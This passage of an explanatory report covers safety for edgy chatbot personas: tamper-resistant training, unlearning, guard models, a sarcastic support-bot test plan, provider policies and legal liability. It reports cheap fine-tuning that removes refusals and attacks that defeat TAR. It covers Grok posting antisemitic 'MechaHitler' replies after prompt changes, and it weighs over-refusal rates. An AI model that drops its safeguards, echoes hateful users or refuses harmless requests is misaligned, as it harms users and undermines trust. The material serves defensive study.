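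In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced this leakage by leaving some good examples uninoculated. They took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait, paired them with many different ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The bad trait leaked less in all six of their tests. Leaving a bad example uninoculated did far more harm than inoculating a good one, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer isn't sure about an example.

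### Safety from 66 personality statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tried to make a model safer without showing it any harmful requests. They trained Qwen3 8B to disagree with 66 statements of the kind found in personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". While the model answered, an automated adversary altered its internal signals to push it towards agreeing:

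$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L_\theta\big(f(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's internal signal for a statement, *δ* is the adversary's change to it, and *ε* limits the size of *δ*. The adversary searches for the change that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change.

Training took minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards, direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak almost never produced harmful answers, and general ability barely changed. The model refused 66% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking requests, up from 53%. A standard version of the method, trained on thousands of harmful requests, refused 99% of them.

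It's less clear that personality made the difference. Versions trained on irrelevant traits, or trained to agree with the bad statements, also became hard to attack eventually, although they lost much more ability in the process. The researchers didn't test whether the protection survives later fine-tuning. The training also conflicts with an edgy persona, because a model trained to reject insulting others may perform poorly as an insult comic. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes a related approach in which fine-tuning gives the model a safe role to play, but a second persona could compete with that role.

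### When the trainer wants the safeguards gone

All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the training. A provider could impose some of them on its own fine-tuning service. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the methods, so the developer has to build in resistance before release.

Tamper-resistant training tries to do this by rehearsing the attack. In TAR, a method from 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version still fails. In simplified form, the developer minimises

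$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

where *a*(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack *a*, and *L*_resist is low when that model is still useless to the attacker. The difficulty is that real attackers don't have to copy the simulated ones. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), re-tests found TAR brittle against simple variations on ordinary fine-tuning.

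Other methods, known as unlearning, try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

The best results come from never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting model as more than ten times as resistant to learning dangerous biological abilities through fine-tuning as models protected after pre-training.

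| Defence | Retraining it withstood |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training (Llama 2-Chat) | Fewer than six updates on harmful examples |
| Leading tamper-resistant unlearning | Several hundred updates |
| Filtered pre-training data | Thousands of updates |

Reviews published in the second half of 2026 still cite those levels, and none reports a defence that holds indefinitely. Even withstanding thousands of updates gives limited protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker still needs suitable text to train on, which for advanced biology may be harder to get than the computing power.

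Filtering the training data limits what a model knows, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A model that has never read about pathogens can still write a fraudulent email or encourage someone to hurt themselves. It can also pick up some of the missing facts from a prompt. For an edgy chatbot, filtering can therefore limit the worst outcomes if someone later removes its refusals.

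### Filters outside the model

A provider can also put a second program, often called a guard model, between the chatbot and the user. It checks each request before it reaches the chatbot, each answer before it reaches the user, or both. Fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't weaken the guard, because the guard has its own weights.

Suppose a newly sarcastic chatbot complies with 5% of harmful requests, and the guard misses 10% of the resulting answers. If the two fail independently, the share that gets through is

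$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

or one harmful request in 200. The failures may not be independent, however. A harmful answer that the chatbot disguises as a joke might fool the guard for the same reason that the chatbot wrote it. Like judge models, guards may also react to swearing, so a company with a profane chatbot should check that its guard isn't blocking harmless answers.

This protection exists only on the computer that runs the guard. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without a guard, even if the developer published one alongside them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users won't have the skill or the motive to remove a model's safeguards, but that determined attackers are a concern. Leaving out the guard, however, takes no skill because it is a separate program.

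### A sarcastic customer-service bot

Suppose a broadband company wants a support chatbot that makes fun of the company's routers. A system prompt may be enough, but if customers keep getting the chatbot to drop this persona, the company might fine-tune it on about 400 conversations. The numbers below are a starting guess, and no study has tested this exact mixture.

| Kind of conversation | Number | Purpose |
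|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions with correct, sarcastic answers | 240 | Teaches the voice |
| Harmful requests with sarcastic refusals that give a reason | 40 | Keeps refusals in the new voice |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, with helpful answers | 40 | Prevents needless refusals |
| Distressed customers with plain, kind answers | 40 | Teaches the chatbot when to stop joking |
| Rude or pushy customers with firm answers | 40 | Teaches it to hold its ground |

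The jokes should be about the router or the company, never the customer. They also shouldn't change the facts, because somebody may follow a sarcastic suggestion to put the router in the bath. "Unplug it for 30 seconds, it needs the rest" is still useful advice. The last row is based on the experiments with disagreeable users, in which models learned to stay polite without giving in.

The harmful requests should include ones a broadband company would really get, such as a man trying to find out where his former partner has moved. A harmless request that sounds harmful might be a customer asking how to kill a frozen connection. Following Zhang and colleagues, the company could first train a trial copy on the voice alone, see which harmful requests it wrongly answers, and write refusals for those.

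Before release, the company should give the same harmful requests to the original model, the sarcastic one, and a copy trained on the same conversations in a plain voice. All three should use the system prompt that customers' chats will use. The plain copy helps separate the effect of the jokes from the effect of the extra training.

The number of test requests limits what a good result can prove. If a model complies with none of *n* harmful requests, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about

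$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If a chatbot refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, it would comply with about 100 of every 10,000 harmful requests it receives in a year.

Besides harmful requests, the company should test harmless requests that sound dangerous, to count needless refusals, and questions about prices and refunds, to check that the chatbot still gets the facts right. It should also write test conversations in which the customer is bereaved, in debt or suicidal, and have people read the replies, since a refusal test wouldn't detect a cruel joke. Some conversations should be long, and some should turn harmful only after a few friendly jokes.

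Dubiński and colleagues' work suggests that testers should also ask the usual questions about ruling the world or being bored both in their standard form and written as support tickets, and with system prompts that request extra bluntness or humour. A chatbot that has learned contempt for customers may show it only when the conversation resembles its training.

If the company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it will have to supply its own outside filter. It should also repeat all the tests each time it retrains the chatbot, even on the same 400 conversations, because two training runs on identical data can produce chatbots that differ in safety.

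## Why do providers allow or forbid edgy customisation?

The broadband company could easily find a provider that lets its chatbot make fun of routers. The big AI companies mostly accept a rude tone when a customer asks for one. They are stricter about sexual content, children and dangerous instructions, and they disagree about who may loosen those limits.

### The case for allowing it

Much of the case for allowing edgy personas is that adults should be free to choose them. If someone wants a chatbot that insults him while it helps him, it's hard to see who is worse off. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, include the aim of "maximizing your control over how you use them". In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI described the assistant as a tool to empower users and developers, and promised to maximise their autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. This argument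 is weaker for a chatbot that serves the public, because the people it insults didn't choose the persona.

Fiction and comedy need unpleasant characters. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of its Model Spec, it wrote that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI allows exceptions for artistic, educational and scientific work. But a novelist can usually get a villain's speech by asking an ordinary chatbot, so creative work is a better argument for relaxing rules on prompts than for giving access to fine-tuning.

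A stricter chatbot also refuses more innocent requests. Suppose 10 requests in every 10,000 are harmful, and the chatbot wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It then refuses about 100 harmless requests to stop at most 10 harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 10 harmful requests were for. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems.

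Security researchers often have to write an attack that exploits a flaw in a program to find out whether the flaw is serious. They complain that a chatbot that refuses all requests for help with this is little use to them. Several companies now offer more permissive models to researchers they have vetted.

### The case against

Some chatbot users are children, and a provider often can't tell which. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a stricter version of ChatGPT that OpenAI began giving in August to every user it detects as under 18. This version uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its Model Spec the same day to clarify which kinds of relationship a chatbot may appropriately have with a teenager. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also lists clearer protections for children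 and teens among its changes.

This is harder to arrange for a customised chatbot on somebody else's website, where OpenAI deals with the developer and may know nothing about the user. An edgy character could also attract teenagers, so a developer who intends it for adults has to do more than write "adults only" in the terms.

Providers also forbid some customisation to protect themselves. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI included protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. If a customised chatbot insults a bereaved customer, the screenshots will probably name the company that made the underlying model. That company has a reason to forbid even some things that do little harm, because it bears much of the embarrassment but earns only a small fee from whoever customised the chatbot.

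A customer can also lose safeguards by accident, as with the imagined school tutor in Qi and colleagues' paper. But polite fine-tuning data can cause this too, so the risk is a reason to test every fine-tuned model rather than to forbid sarcasm in particular.

### OpenAI's checks on fine-tuned models

OpenAI has changed course more visibly than its competitors. When it opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' data to preserve the model's safety features. Within two months, Qi and colleagues showed that the screening didn't work. OpenAI kept offering fine-tuning, with a sarcastic chatbot called Marv as a teaching example, and encouraged people to use the service. When it launched GPT-4o fine-tuning in 2024, it gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day for about a month, enough to train 33 chatbots like Marv daily at 30,000 tokens each.

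OpenAI also tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. It advises customers to run their own tests too.

None of the 13 categories covers swearing, sarcasm or ordinary insults. One covers harassment, but only when it includes violence or serious harm. In its definition of hate, OpenAI classes hateful content aimed at a group such as chess players as harassment, so a chatbot that merely sneered at them would probably pass. An erotic persona would probably fail, and a villain who dwells on his murders might fail too.

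These tests check the trained model's behaviour, which matters because screening the training data can miss harmful effects. But they cover only the listed categories, so a model that tells a grieving person a cruel but non-violent joke might pass them all.

### Rules on tone

OpenAI's default voice was always adjustable. OpenAI described it in the earlier announcement as warm, empathetic and helpful, and said the Model Spec also covered how to adapt it. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, customisation in OpenAI's own products could not override anything stronger than a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow the same principle but required only that they obey its usage policies.

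OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style and added a default about following social norms.

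For an edgy chatbot, this probably means that context matters more. A request for insults is easy to interpret on a comedy site but harder in a conversation about debt. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI still sets the boundaries and developers direct their applications within them. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and didn't help with difficult cases. Mockery raises many difficult cases, so this could be a problem for anyone building a rude persona.

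### Adult content

OpenAI has been far more hesitant about sex than about swearing. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. Nolan (2025) notes in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the company was already under scrutiny over how the chatbot affected its users.

OpenAI planned to launch erotic chats in ChatGPT in December, delayed them to the first quarter of 2026, and in March put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from those three groups, citing the Financial Times. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot reports that OpenAI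 also told the press it was refocusing on other products.

In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult-content option still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. OpenAI still says it wants to treat adults like adults, but it hasn't released the product that this principle was meant to justify. Age checks seem to be a large part of the problem, because a company that can't reliably tell adults from children can't give adults much that it would withhold from children.

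### Why did OpenAI close its fine-tuning service?

The closure has come in stages.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Customers who haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train another |
| October 23, 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can't start new training jobs |
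| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with fine-tuned copies |

The October date comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists models due for retirement, and the January 14 shutdown date comes from a later copy of that page. So a customer who trains a new Marv on GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will normally have it for eight days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

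OpenAI's public timeline gives no reason for the closure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes a reason from the company's email to developers: "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI added that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, so fewer customers need fine-tuning.

The quoted explanation is plausible, and it doesn't mention safety. The friends who trained GPT-3.5 to be rude did so because it was bad at being rude on request, and they wouldn't have had that reason with a model that follows instructions well. The slow timetable also fits a business decision better than an emergency. If OpenAI had thought the service too dangerous, it would be odd to let its most active customers keep training for another eight months.

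Cost may matter too. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money. Sawers quotes a consultant, Rinat Abdullin, who thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and customers compared with the alternatives. (Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing AI systems without retraining them, so it has an interest in that conclusion.)

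Whatever the motive, the closure helps safety by removing the route outsiders used to strip GPT-3.5 Turbo of its refusals for 20 cents. But it also pushes people who still want a model trained to speak in a particular voice towards other services, or towards open-weight models that nobody checks after training. Sawers reported in May that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and that customers could fine-tune Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Earlier in the year, Microsoft advertised that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o, and it planned to keep fine-tuned copies running until March 31, 2027.

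One alternative is OpenAI's own gpt-oss models, which anyone can fine-tune at home. They have a permissive licence and a very short usage policy that mainly requires users to obey the law. Using ChatGPT to write the training examples is riskier, because the November update clarified OpenAI's restrictions on using its models' outputs to train substitutes for its products. A hobbyist's sarcastic chatbot may be too small for anyone to care about, but a company selling one could have a problem.

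### Grok in July 2025

Companies that rely on prompts instead of fine-tuning can still get an edgy persona badly wrong. The best-known failure involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Edginess was part of the product from its launch in 2023, when xAI said Grok had a "rebellious streak" and advised people who hate humour not to use it.

On July 8, 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior" and traced it to an update in the code that feeds instructions to the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update had been active for 16 hours.

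xAI then removed instructions one at a time to find which were responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

xAI said these instructions made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values in some conversations. The instruction to match the tone was especially harmful because it led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing. xAI deleted the old code and promised to publish the bot's new system prompt.

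Instructions rather than fine-tuning caused the episode, so xAI could fix it by deleting the offending lines, without retraining the model.

The instructions may not fully explain Grok's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' test prompt contained the same phrase about politically correct people, and it didn't make the original GPT-4.1 misaligned. Grok had two other instructions and a stream of hateful posts to imitate, which may be enough to explain the difference. Its training may also have made it more easily influenced by such prompts. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text, and outsiders couldn't repeat its tests on the same system.

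"Match the user's tone" looks like the riskiest instruction in an edgy prompt, because a character that copies whoever is talking will be as bad as the worst person in the thread, while a fixed sarcastic character has its own manner.

### What the other companies allow

xAI remains the most permissive of the large American providers about tone. Its consumer terms warn that Grok may respond with coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence, depending on the features a user picks and the language they use. TechSpot contrasts its "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails with ChatGPT. That approach has had costs. In January 2026, after people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, regulators in several countries began investigations and X restricted the feature.

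Under Anthropic's constitution, users and businesses can change Claude's manner, but Claude should keep its core principles. A user can ask for profanity or harsh feedback, and a business can give Claude another name and personality. Some limits apply no matter who is asking, such as the ban on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

| Company | What customers can loosen | What stays fixed |
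|---|---|---|
| xAI | Tone, with crude humour and some sexual content | Bans on sexual content involving children and on illegal uses |
| Anthropic | Tone, profanity, name and personality | Core principles and a short list of absolute limits |
| Google | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content | Protections against the worst harms, including harm to children |
| Amazon | For approved customers, moderation of safety, sensitive content, fairness and security topics | Controls that protect children and privacy |
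| Microsoft | Filter strength, with approval needed to switch filters off | Its code of conduct for customers |
| Open-weight makers | In practice, everything | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |

Google's and Amazon's settings work differently. Google's adjustable filters are programs that run outside the model, so a developer who turns them off still has a model that declines many requests. Amazon's settings control how its own Nova models handle sensitive material. Customers must first show a business need, such as moderating violent videos, which requires a model that will describe them.

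Requiring approval makes sense for a request like that, where the reason matters and the text alone doesn't reveal it. It seems excessive for a chatbot customised only to swear.

Microsoft is the most cautious of the group about personality. In October 2025 its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company would not provide erotic chatbots. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which puts human control above capability and finishing the task. THE Journal reports that a model following the code should fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft's priorities would allow a sarcastic assistant, but not a character so rebellious that it ignores instructions.

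Makers of open-weight models can forbid certain uses but have little power to prevent them. Meta's licence for Llama bans harassment and illegal activity, among other things. A licence may deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does very little to stop an anonymous person who has a copy of the weights. Thousands of unfiltered models are already in circulation.

### Permissive models for vetted users

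The clearest case of providers deliberately offering fewer refusals is in security work. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to be more permissive about legitimate security tasks, and limited access to vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to November 5. On the same day OpenAI announced the retirement of a preview model, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, and recommended switching to "the most capable cyber model available to you". That wording suggests different customers have access to different models.

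Anthropic similarly gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

Vetting helps because a defender and a criminal may send exactly the same request, so no amount of training on the text can separate them. Suppose 5% of the people who want attack code are criminals, and a vetting process admits 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the criminals. The share of criminals among the people admitted is then

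$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.05}{0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.90} \approx 0.3\%$$

In this invented example, the share of criminals falls from one in 20 to about one in 340, but one honest applicant in ten is turned away. Those honest applicants are likely to be students, hobbyists and researchers in poor countries, who may find it hard to prove what they do. Some of them will use open-weight models instead, as will criminals.

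### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they made them. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't find out how much the original used, the limit is a third of a fixed threshold instead.

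A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token. If *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, the test is roughly

$$6ND_{\text{fine-tuning}} > \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6ND_{\text{original}}$$

*N* cancels out, so the modifier would need to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so someone fine-tuning it would have to use five trillion. A Marv-sized job uses 30,000, about 170 million times fewer. None of the cheap fine-tuning that makes a chatbot rude or removes its refusals comes close to that threshold.

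The Commission chose compute as a proxy for how much a modification changes a model's abilities and risks. Compute is a reasonable guide to changes in abilities but a poor one to lost safeguards, since fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because any threshold low enough to cover that fine-tuning would also cover every small business that teaches a chatbot its house style.

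Modifiers who fall below the line still have legal responsibilities. A company that offers a chatbot in the EU has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and ordinary laws on fraud, threats and data protection apply. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer, regardless of how much compute the modification used. Courts will have to decide whether a small LoRA add-on that removes a model's refusals is a substantial modification, and there is a good argument that it is.

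The United States has no equivalent federal rule, and courts are deciding responsibility case by case. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

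Those suits concern OpenAI's own product and settings, so they won't directly settle who pays when a customer fine-tunes a model and the result hurts somebody. They could still affect that question, because if a company can be liable for overstating how safe its chatbot is, it will be careful about promising that a customised version keeps its safeguards.

An earlier case dealt more directly with shared responsibility. After a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide, his mother sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including one against Google as the maker of a component in the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether that claim was right.

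A provider's contract can make the customer responsible for what the customer's chatbot does, but an injured person who never signed it can try to sue both the provider and the customer. It is safest for the broadband company to assume that it will be held responsible for its chatbot's behaviour. It wrote the jokes, chose the training data and gave its customers access to the chatbot, and it was best placed to test how the chatbot treats someone in distress.
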